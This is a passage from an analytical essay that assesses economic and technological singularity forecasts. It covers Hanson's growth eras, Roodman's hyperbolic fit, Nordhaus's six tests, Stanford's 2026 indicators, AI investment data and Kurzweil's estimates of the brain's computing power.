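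Hanson supports the pattern by counting the growth of animal brains, and even the expansion of the universe, as earlier eras. By his 2004 figures, the largest brains doubled in size about 300 times faster than the distances between galaxies, and the forager population doubled about 150 times faster than brains. But these eras measure different things, and brain size is not an early form of economic output. With so many quantities to choose from, it would not be surprising to find some whose growth rates differ by a few hundred times. Hanson calls the two earliest eras very speculative.

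The data for the forager era are also thin. Hanson replaced three old population estimates that DeLong had used with two newer ones, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Together with the 4 million people alive just before farming, they give doubling times of about 220,000 and 250,000 years. These rates are similar, but three points can't show how the population changed between them. The genetic study behind the estimates found only that steady exponential growth could not be ruled out, which is much weaker than evidence for it.

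A commenter on *Two recent talks*, a post on Hanson's blog, raised a related objection about the later eras, arguing that the farming figure rests on population alone and that industrial growth accelerated gradually. Economists estimate that income per person grew by 0.1 percent a year in Western Europe in the 1600s, then by up to 0.4 or 0.5 percent in eighteenth-century Britain, and faster after 1800.

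In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson agreed that the early data are "pretty poor" and proposed a test. If the eras are real, he argued, growth should have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to the established farming world of 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. Archaeologists had by then found stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. Both finds fit a gradual change better than a sudden one.

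They are weak evidence for eras, though, because we would also expect a gradual change if growth had been accelerating all along. The test also revises the 2000 paper, in which the switch to farming was sharp and only the switch to industry was smooth.

### Separate eras or one curve

The main rival reading of the same record is a single accelerating curve, which goes back to von Foerster and Kremer. If Y is world output, the simplest version is

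$dY/dt = sY^{1+B}$

where s is a constant. This is the knowledge equation with φ = 1 + B, so growth is hyperbolic whenever B is above zero. Von Foerster's population equation, with k rounded to 1, has B = 1. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky considers it undisputed that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been much faster than before, and leaves open whether the cause was continuous acceleration or a new mode.

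David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), published by Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to fit one curve. Roodman cites Kremer and Hanson as influences, and credits Hanson with being the first to study output instead of population over such a long period. Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so a run of good or bad luck can push the economy off its expected path for a long time. The Industrial Revolution can then be a lucky stretch on one curve instead of the start of a new era. His fit has B above zero, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Like Sandberg and Ord, he does not take the infinity literally.

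Hanson compared the two readings in 2000 and found that his eras fitted far better. Their average error was 1.7 percent, while the best hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favored the eras, because his preferred equation has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three. Ben Garfinkel challenged the one-curve reading in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. In the discussion of it, Roodman wrote that neither Hanson nor Garfinkel had systematically addressed how to measure the quality of a fit, and that Kremer's was the only earlier paper he had found that did. He also warned that readers could think Garfinkel had rejected acceleration in general, when some of his results reject only the particular speed B = 1.

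The last sixty years favour Hanson. World output has grown eightfold since 1965. If B were 1, the growth rate should also have risen eightfold, and even with B as low as 0.2 it should have risen by half. Instead it fell by almost half. Roodman replies that there have been slowdowns before and that each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. He writes that it is impossible to be sure whether this time is different.

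Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900 after a long acceleration. That also fits Hanson's picture of a steady industrial era, but growth could instead have followed a single curve for most of history and departed from it when fertility fell, as in Kremer's fuller model.

The better test is whether the growth rate rose during the farming era, as a single curve requires, or stayed constant, as Hanson's eras require. Kremer's data show the growth rate rising with population over the very long run. But estimates of world population in the year 1 differ by more than a factor of two, enough to make the growth rate over the next thousand years look either constant or rising. Roodman himself acknowledges that with data this bad, elaborate statistics may add little to a verbal argument.

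If growth follows a single curve, growth rates should climb for decades before anything dramatic happens, and long stagnation counts against the forecast. On Hanson's reading, growth can stay level until a few years before the jump, so steady growth today isn't evidence against one. This also makes his forecast hard to refute before its date.

### Hanson's later views and the forecasts of 2026

Hanson thought the published article overstated his confidence. He explained on his blog that his last draft had said the economy "may" go through a break "just as dramatic" as the farming and industrial revolutions, but the magazine printed that he expected one more dramatic than either. He kept the forecast itself. *Testing My Growth Model* forecasts a change "within a century or so", completed in about five years, to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

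The growth paper cites an earlier projection, based on Hanson's historical fits, that has already failed. It put the median date for a switch to a doubling time of one or two years at around 2025. He noted that the uncertainty was large, and he conceded in the 2000 paper that the method is worse at predicting dates than growth rates.

In 2019 Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would know more about the problem later. This is hard to reconcile with his 2004 warning that a switch to a new growth era could go from barely noticeable to overwhelming in five years, and that people who waited to see it might have no time to prepare.

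His web page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists AI risk among his recent subjects, along with the worldwide fall in fertility, which he blames on cultural drift. In his 1998 formula, fertility matters for growth only until machines take over the work. If human population growth stopped, output growth would fall from 4.3 to 3.5 percent a year in the human economy but stay at 45 percent in the machine one.

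Forecasters in the AI industry now predict unusually fast economic growth, though most of their rates are far below Hanson's. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of these forecasts, including 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and yearly doublings in the 2030s from Sholto Douglas, a researcher there. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline for advanced economies is 4 to 5 percent.

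At that baseline rate, an economy doubles about every 15 years, which would be ordinary industrial growth by Hanson's standard. Amodei's 10 to 15 percent means a doubling every five to seven years, roughly the pace the 2000 fit projected industrial growth would eventually reach anyway. Of these forecasts, only yearly doubling would be a clear change of era, and even that is a 15-fold jump in the growth rate, a quarter as large as the smaller of Hanson's two precedents.

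## Nordhaus's tests: looking for an economic singularity in the data

Hanson's forecast lets growth stay level until a few years before the jump, so we can hardly test it with growth figures alone. The economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looked for other quantities that should also change. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) built a model in which better computing makes the whole economy accelerate, and derived tests from that model. Nordhaus (2017), a revised draft under the same title, describes the tests in detail, and Nordhaus (2021) is the published article.

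The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. But people also need physical goods such as food, and making things also takes labour, energy and materials. For Nordhaus, whether an economic singularity happens depends on how easily information can replace those other inputs.

### When capital builds capital

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers. As machines get cheaper, their share of spending grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1.

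A simple production function shows why this matters. Let M be the effective quantity of machines (their number K times their efficiency A) and L the quantity of labour. Output is

$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}M^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$, with $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$

The table holds labour at 1 and lets machines multiply.

| Machines, M | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
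| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 1.9998 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,500 | 1,000 | 1.999998 |

With σ at 0.5, a million times as many machines cannot quite double output. With σ at 2, the same increase leaves 99.9 percent of all income going to the machines' owners, and output is nearly proportional to AK. People save part of that output and spend it on more machines, which produce more output. If A stayed fixed, the economy would grow at a steady rate without any extra workers. If A keeps rising, the growth rate rises with it.

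Nordhaus's simulation assumes a constant workforce, a 10 percent annual improvement in machine efficiency and a σ of 1.25. Growth passes 200 percent a year, the top of his chart, after about 70 years, and wages grow explosively too. Wages also rise in the table, where setting σ at 2 increases them 500-fold even as labour's share falls from 50 percent to 0.1 percent. In Hanson's model, wages fall once machines can do the same jobs, but that model assumes that machines replace people perfectly. Nordhaus gets a similar result for any group of workers whom machines can replace perfectly.

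### A task that stays human

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat the economy as many tasks that complement one another, so the least productive tasks limit total output.

Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of each of ten tasks, and each of 100 workers can do one unit of any task a day. With ten workers on each task, the economy makes ten units a day. Machines then take over nine of the tasks, and they are so cheap and plentiful that those tasks never limit output. All 100 workers move to the tenth task, and output rises to 100 units a day. It stays there until someone finds a way to speed up the tenth task, however good the machines become at the other nine. The workers also earn nearly all the income, because their work is the only scarce input.

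In this economy, output is proportional to 1/x, where x is the fraction of tasks left to people, so growth depends on how quickly x falls. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by about 2 percent a year indefinitely. After 150 years people do only 5 percent of the original tasks, but growth has not sped up. Aghion and colleagues get steady growth of this kind from a fuller model, in which capital's share of income levels off at around a third.

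If machines instead take over 1 percent of the *original* tasks every year, output follows a hyperbola: after t years it is 100/(100 − t) times its starting level. Growth is 1 percent a year at first, 2 percent after 50 years and 10 percent after 90. At year 100 humans have no tasks left, and only the number of machines limits output.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy where production generates the data that train machines to do further tasks. If people can also accumulate capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even when tasks are strong complements. They contrast this with Nordhaus's result, which requires easy substitution between machines and labour. A low elasticity of substitution measured today describes only the current division of work, so it is weaker evidence against a singularity than it first appears.

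Weak links explain a lot about past growth. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. He thinks automating intelligence could well accelerate growth, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

### Growth without limit and infinite output

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, so only Type II is a mathematical singularity. Nordhaus's accelerating economy is Type I.

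Full automation of production, with ordinary technical progress, gives Type I. Output is then AK, and it grows at the rate

$g_Y = g + sA - \delta$

where g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. For illustration, let g be 2 percent, s 25 percent and δ 5 percent, and let yearly output start at a third of the capital stock. Growth is then about 5 percent at the start, 20 percent after 50 years and 59 percent after 100. Even an economy that needed no workers would take decades to reach the rates that people associate with the word "singularity".

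Type II arises when machines also do all the research. New ideas then arrive at the rate

$dA/dt = K A^{\varphi}$

More ideas raise output, higher output funds more machines, and those machines produce more ideas. If φ is above zero, output becomes infinite in finite time.

Partial automation can be enough if σ is exactly 1. Let α be the automated share of production tasks, β the automated share of research tasks and η the exponent on technology in the production function. A Type II explosion follows if

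$\dfrac{\eta\,\beta}{(1-\alpha)(1-\varphi)} > 1$

With η at 1 and half of each kind of task automated, the left side is 2 if φ is ½, so output explodes. If φ is −1, which means ideas get much harder to find, the left side is ½, too low for an explosion. The economist Philip Trammell found a mistake in the original proof and corrected it. The case where σ is 1 matters because estimates of σ for the whole economy are close to that value. Nordhaus's model gives constant growth in this case because it leaves out machines that do research.

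Aghion and colleagues raise much the same obstacles as Thorstad: bottlenecks, ideas that become harder to find and physical limits. They add that AI could make inventions obsolete so quickly that nobody would profit from human research, even though some innovation might still need it. Growth could therefore fall. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that standard models can produce this outcome, as well as a permanently higher growth rate and both types of explosion.

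### Six tests and two distant dates

Nordhaus first looked at what people buy. If consumers shifted their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest, fast-improving industries would dominate the economy, and overall growth would rise towards their rate. Across 89 categories of American spending from 1929 to 2012, he found a slight shift away from those goods, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

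His other tests concern production. To date the singularity, he defines it as economic growth above 20 percent a year. In his simulation, growth passes that level when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. The table gives the results from the 2017 draft.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, and impossible to distinguish from it reliably | Ambiguous | None |
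| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital rises faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | None |
| Information capital takes a growing share of all capital | Rising, mostly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive | More than 100 years away |
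| Productivity surges outside the computing industries, revealing gains that official figures miss | No broad surge up to 2014 | Negative | None |

Accounts of the tests differ. The six that Stanford researchers attribute to the 2021 article match this table. But a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, omits the elasticity and mismeasurement tests and includes two others, that capital goods should become very cheap and that wages should rise faster and faster. Neither was happening. On either list, only the two slow upward trends support a singularity, and both imply a date around 2100 or later.

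Nordhaus's projected dates are the weakest part of his analysis. He extended the recent trends at their current pace, which he admits is primitive, but a singularity by definition speeds up. If his model is right and the loop starts, capital's share will reach 80 percent sooner than he projected. The rise in capital's share could also have nothing to do with computers. He did not know its cause and noted that housing or faulty measurement might explain much of it.

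### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab regularly updates a version of Nordhaus's tests for the United States. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of his signs: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The lab dropped the elasticity because nobody can estimate it promptly and consistently, and dropped unmeasured productivity for a similar reason.

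It sensibly dropped the ratio of capital to output, because an explosion might push that ratio up or down. In the first table, with σ at 2, the ratio of effective machines to output rises from 1 to 3.3 and then 3.9, but it can never exceed 4, so it doesn't keep accelerating. The ratio of the raw number of machines to output would eventually fall if the machines kept getting more efficient.

The lab added output growth, interest rates and energy use, among other measures. Interest rates can move before growth does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. The lab also traces each dollar spent on a product down the supply chain to measure how much goes to owners of capital. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines with no human labour anywhere in the chain.

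These were the ratings on July 1, 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity; labour productivity; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics, and for the highest-scoring industry; total energy use |

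The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. In its June version of the ratings, interest rates were still neutral. The lab's research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), revised on August 10, uses the May ratings (seven neutral, three mild and two strong) and reaches the same conclusion.

Six of the twelve ratings are positive, but chance alone would produce two or three. The lab simulates how each series would have behaved if it had stayed around its 2010 level, then counts a result in the top fifth of the simulations as mild evidence and one in the top twentieth as strong. Both series rated strong were rising long before modern AI, and the lab deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence. The three series that measure growth most directly, output and the two kinds of productivity, are all rated neutral.

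### Did productivity jump in 2025?

The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, has given a more hopeful reading of the productivity figures than the one in his own scoreboard. He estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Statisticians had just cut their count of new jobs by about 403,000, while output was growing at 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, so output had grown with fewer workers than first counted.

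Brynjolfsson's explanation is a "J-curve". When a major technology arrives, firms first spend time and money retraining staff and redesigning their work, and measured productivity dips. The gains come later, and he thinks they have begun. He concedes that the data are noisy and that confirming a trend takes several quarters. The Decoder objects that spending on AI infrastructure, rather than the use of AI, may account for much of the growth, and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

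Other measures are much less encouraging. By some estimates, growth in utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity has been close to zero. This measure excludes gains in output per hour that come from buying more equipment or working staff and machines harder. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

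That seems the better reading for now. Even if Brynjolfsson is right, 2.7 percent growth is good for an industrial economy in a single year but far below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent.

### What record investment implies

The companies building AI are behaving as if much more is coming. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and in June they expected $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure equals 2.4 percent of American output, compared with a peak of about 1.5 percent in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

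From this they work out how productive the firms must believe AI has become. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the 2022 spending just replaced those losses. The stock was then worth 155/0.25, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the firms will have spent $2,452 billion. If they enlarge the stock by a factor m in the first year and maintain it for three more, then

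$m = \left(\dfrac{2452}{620} + 0.75\right) / \, 1.75 \approx 2.7$

In the model, the most profitable stock of equipment is proportional to productivity, so the firms are investing as if productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for another jump of the same size in 2029 and in 2030, each with a 50 percent chance. With no further jumps, AI adds 5 percentage points to output by 2030. With both jumps, which they call the "singularity" scenario, it adds 58 points, though their introduction gives about 40. Spread over four years, 58 points is about 12 percent a year, which is extraordinary but still short of Nordhaus's definition. They chose the 50 percent chance because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty, so it is not an estimate either.

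Investment shows what managers expect, and they can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment could reflect a bubble, or a race in which every firm builds as if it will win. To test for a race, they repeat the calculation assuming each firm expects to be the only survivor, and still get jumps from 2-fold for Amazon to 6-fold for Oracle. This check addresses the race explanation, but not the possibility that all the firms are too optimistic.

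A deeper problem is that their model simply adds the AI sector's output to the rest of the economy's. If the two sectors complement each other, the rest of the economy will hold AI back, which is what Nordhaus's elasticity is meant to capture. They recognise this possibility but treat it only as part of the uncertainty about future jumps.

Their results also weaken one of Stanford's indicators. In their model, expecting booms raises safe interest rates by only about half a percentage point, because people facing such an uncertain future also want safe assets. Investors could therefore expect very fast growth without interest rates rising much.

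### Would the indicators move too late?

Several people involved in measuring AI's effects distrust the usual statistics. When Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its indicators, it warned that conventional figures can miss real changes or show them only long afterwards. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the AI boom won't appear in productivity data until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which announced a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, the economist Anton Korinek says that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

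A change may appear late in the data because statisticians are slow to record it or because firms are slow to make it. Slow recording matters little for something as large as a singularity. If growth jumped from 2 to 20 percent, the one-year average that the lab uses would reach 6.5 percent within three months. But a measure that detects the jump promptly may still give no advance warning of it.

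Nordhaus expected plenty of warning, because in his model capital's share rises slowly for decades before the singularity. The example with ten tasks suggests there could be less. If machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks every year, the growth rate reaches 10 percent ten years before the last human task disappears. If a single advance let machines do all the remaining tasks at once, growth could look normal until that year. Steady indicators are therefore good evidence that a transformation has not happened yet, but much weaker evidence that one won't happen in the next five years.

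Payroll records might show an effect sooner. Stanford's research note reports that since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages the gap is small, with employment growing by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Economists disagree about the cause, and one study cited in the note finds that remote work can explain a similar pattern in junior hiring.

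Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If so, the statistics showing little effect so far are roughly accurate, because most organisations have barely begun to change. The Federal Reserve paper's evidence that firms use AI lightly supports this, as do some recent surveys in which reported use of AI at work has fallen.

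A reader had already put a version of this argument to Nordhaus, pointing out that businesses took decades to learn how to use steam and electricity. He replied that those inventions multiplied human work, while a singularity would replace the intelligence behind it. Going from two pilots to one doubles a pilot's productivity, but going from one to none removes the human limit. That is a fair answer about the end state, but people still have to certify the aircraft and decide to fly in it. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect gradual change wherever machines must fit into existing organisations, but a weaker one inside an AI company, where the same people build and use the tools.

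## Kurzweil's 2045: accelerating technology and computers as powerful as a brain

Ray Kurzweil expected the economy to speed up long before Nordhaus went looking for signs of it. He also gave the singularity its best-known date, 2045, in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His argument runs as follows:

1. Computing power per dollar grows at least exponentially.
2. Cheap computers therefore come to match one human brain, and later all human brains together.
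3. Scans of the brain show engineers how to program those computers.
4. People merge with the resulting machines.
5. By 2045 the merger has multiplied human intelligence so many times that history breaks, and this is the singularity.

Kurzweil's predictions of growing computing power and a break in 2045 are about the pace of change. He also predicts that computers will match the brain's computing power, which would make them brain-like only in a weak sense. Taking a program from brain scans would make them brain-like in a stronger sense, because they would share some of the brain's structure. His prediction that people will merge with machines is about what people will become. Someone could accept the growth curve and reject everything about brains, but Kurzweil's timetable depends on both, because he measures computers' progress by comparing their computing power with the brain's.

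### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that any evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because it uses its best products to make the next ones. A single method, such as shrinking transistors, improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then stops improving, but another method replaces it and the overall growth continues. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. This speed had doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He counted Moore's law as the fifth method and expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits replacing it.

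The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts this into equations. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the knowledge of how to build computers and N the money spent on computing. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing in use, and that spending grows exponentially:

$V = c_1 W, \quad dW/dt = c_2 N V, \quad N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}$

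Substituting gives $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 c_3\, e^{c_4 t}\, W$, and the solution is

$W = W_0 \exp\!\left(\dfrac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\, e^{c_4 t}\right)$

This is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. Kurzweil also considers hyperbolic growth, $dW/dt = W^a$ with $a > 1$, but rejects it because matter and energy seem finite. So his singularity is not a mathematical one. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he was comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, which he thinks is difficult but not impossible to see past.

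Nothing special happens on the curve in 2045. The formula he fitted to the historical data, with S for calculations per second per $1,000 in year Y, is

$S = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(Y-1900)/100}\, -\, 11}$

The appendix puts the world's spending on computing at a trillion dollars a year in 2005. If spending stays at that level, the formula implies that the computers bought in 2045 will have about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains. The ratio reaches a billion roughly four years later, or sooner if spending grows. Kurzweil's statements vary by a similar amount. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting a billionfold increase in intelligence by 2045, while his 2024 book, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, puts the increase at "many millions-fold". The 2045 date is best read as his judgement of when a smooth curve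 will have gone far enough.

Kurzweil also claims, much more broadly, that the pace of technical progress as a whole doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Unlike computing per dollar, progress as a whole has no unit or price record. Many technologies have not accelerated; airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

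### How much computing a brain does

To turn a growth curve into a date for brain-equivalent computing, a forecaster needs a number for the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, got one from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

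$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) forecast that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

The weakest part of Moravec's estimate is the scaling from retina to brain. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1980s he had scaled by number of neurons instead of size, and got 10¹³ instructions per second. With the neuron counts in his 1998 text, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, that method would give only 10¹², a hundredth of his 1998 figure, even if the rest of the brain works like a retina. Moravec was also estimating the computing power needed for very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. His figure allows each neuron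 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one.

Kurzweil instead based his 2001 estimate on connections, multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The 2005 appendix uses 10¹⁶ for reproducing what each brain region does, and 10¹⁹ for simulating the details of every neuron and connection.

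The most thorough later estimate is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith compared four methods and gave less weight to Moravec's, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ below 10 percent. These figures estimate what would be enough, and the minimum could be far lower because the most efficient way to do a task may not be the brain's.

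The table shows when $1,000 would buy each amount of computing. One column uses Kurzweil's formula. The other starts from 10¹³ in 2020, a figure calculated from a chip price in Carlsmith's report, and assumes a doubling every two years.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retina scaled up by size (1998) | 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 2027 |
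| Probably enough (2020) | 10¹⁵ | 2020 | 2033 |
| Functions of all brain regions (2005) | 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2040 |
| Top of the plausible range (2020) | 10¹⁷ | 2026 | 2047 |
| Every neuron in detail (2005) | 10¹⁹ | 2032 | 2060 |
| Less than a 10 percent chance of needing more (2020) | 10²¹ | 2037 | 2073 |

Suppose a forecaster assumes 10¹⁶ and the right number is 10¹⁹. A thousand is almost exactly 2¹⁰, so computers need ten more doublings. At two years each, the date slips by 20 years, from 2040 to 2060. In general, if the estimate is too low by a factor E and the doubling time is D, the date slips by

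$D \log_2 E$

Kurzweil estimated that a thousandfold error about the brain's computing power would move the date by only about nine years, because his doubling times keep shrinking. He is right that even a huge error of this kind moves the date by decades at most. The doubling time deserves more attention than it usually gets, since the two columns differ by 17 years with the same 10¹⁶.

So far hardware has fallen behind his curve. The V100, the chip in Carlsmith's comparison, did about 10¹⁴ operations per second for roughly $10,000, or 10¹³ per $1,000. The formula passes 10¹³ in 2013 and gives a hundred times more for 2020. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil predicted another billionfold gain per dollar within 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. Nvidia's H100, which many AI companies use, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per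 second and has sold for around $30,000. That is three times as much per dollar as the V100 offered five years earlier.

AI companies made up the difference by spending more. One H100 chip reaches Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second. A data centre with 100,000 of them, a size that Elon Musk's company xAI reached in 2024, does about 10²⁰, which is enough for every row of the table except the last. If the brain estimates are anywhere near right, the leading companies have had as much computing power as a brain for years, though Carlsmith warns that memory and the speed of moving data also limit what a machine can do.

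### Which program to run

Two identical computers can perform the same number of operations per second while one translates a novel and the other adds zeros. Knowing how many operations a computer can perform doesn't tell us which program to run on it. So a machine with as much computing power as a brain may not be able to do what a brain does, and every forecast of human-level AI based on hardware needs a further argument that it will.

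In 2001 Kurzweil called the hardware necessary but not sufficient, and proposed studying the brain to get the software. He expected researchers to slice and scan frozen brains, and by about 2030 to send robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of living ones. Engineers would then model the brain region by region, as Lloyd Watts had already done for part of the hearing system. Kurzweil also expected people to copy individual minds this way, but he thought the more common use would be to apply the brain's methods in machines that didn't copy a particular person.

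Moravec relied more on hardware. In a 1998 paper, he argued that AI tends to improve at the pace that researchers' computers get faster. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Robin Hanson asked whether, in that case, one could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. The last decade has made "no" a less obvious answer than it must have seemed then.

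The reason is training, in which an algorithm runs a neural network over and over on examples and adjusts it after each batch. Carlsmith describes training as turning computing power and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Training does link hardware to programs, but the computation needed to train a network is different from the computation needed to run it. One image-recognition network he cites uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. Knowing how fast a brain runs is therefore not enough to work out how much training a machine needs to match it.

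### Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In October 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's route to the software in an article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that the software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch, and he thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

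His main reason was what he and Greaves called the "complexity brake". In the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they argue that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs in brain science come irregularly, so nobody can schedule them as Moore's law does for computing. Scanning the brain would not solve this problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with birds, whose flight cannot be simulated from a complete diagram of their anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

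In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. The complaint is partly fair, as the book has a whole chapter on software. But even the essay contains an answer to the complexity brake. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, so the brain's initial design fits into roughly 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time. That is far too little to list the brain's connections one by one, so brain regions must repeat the same patterns many times, and researchers can learn a pattern without tracing every connection.

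That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the brain is endlessly complicated, but a weaker one to Allen, because a short program can still be very hard to find. Writing out the number of possible files of 100 million bytes would take about 240 million digits. The genome is also a recipe for growing a brain inside a living body, and having the recipe may not tell someone how the finished brain thinks.

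AI Impacts judged Allen's claims about the speed of progress too qualitative to settle whether the software would arrive by a given date. Later developments have settled much of that question. Allen and Greaves thought nobody could write the software for a singularity without first gaining a deep scientific understanding of how thinking works. Engineers still lack that understanding, but they have built systems that do many hours' worth of skilled work unaided. They built them from scratch, an approach Allen had dismissed along with the others. Allen correctly predicted that brain science would not produce the software soon, but he also expected this to hold up everything else, which it did not.

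Kurzweil's favourite route, which relied on nanorobots, wasn't the one that worked either. But in his 2001 essay he also suggested training massively parallel neural networks and having computers read all of the world's literature, which is very close to how companies later built language models. He expected machines to understand what they read by the 2010s.

### The economic forecasts

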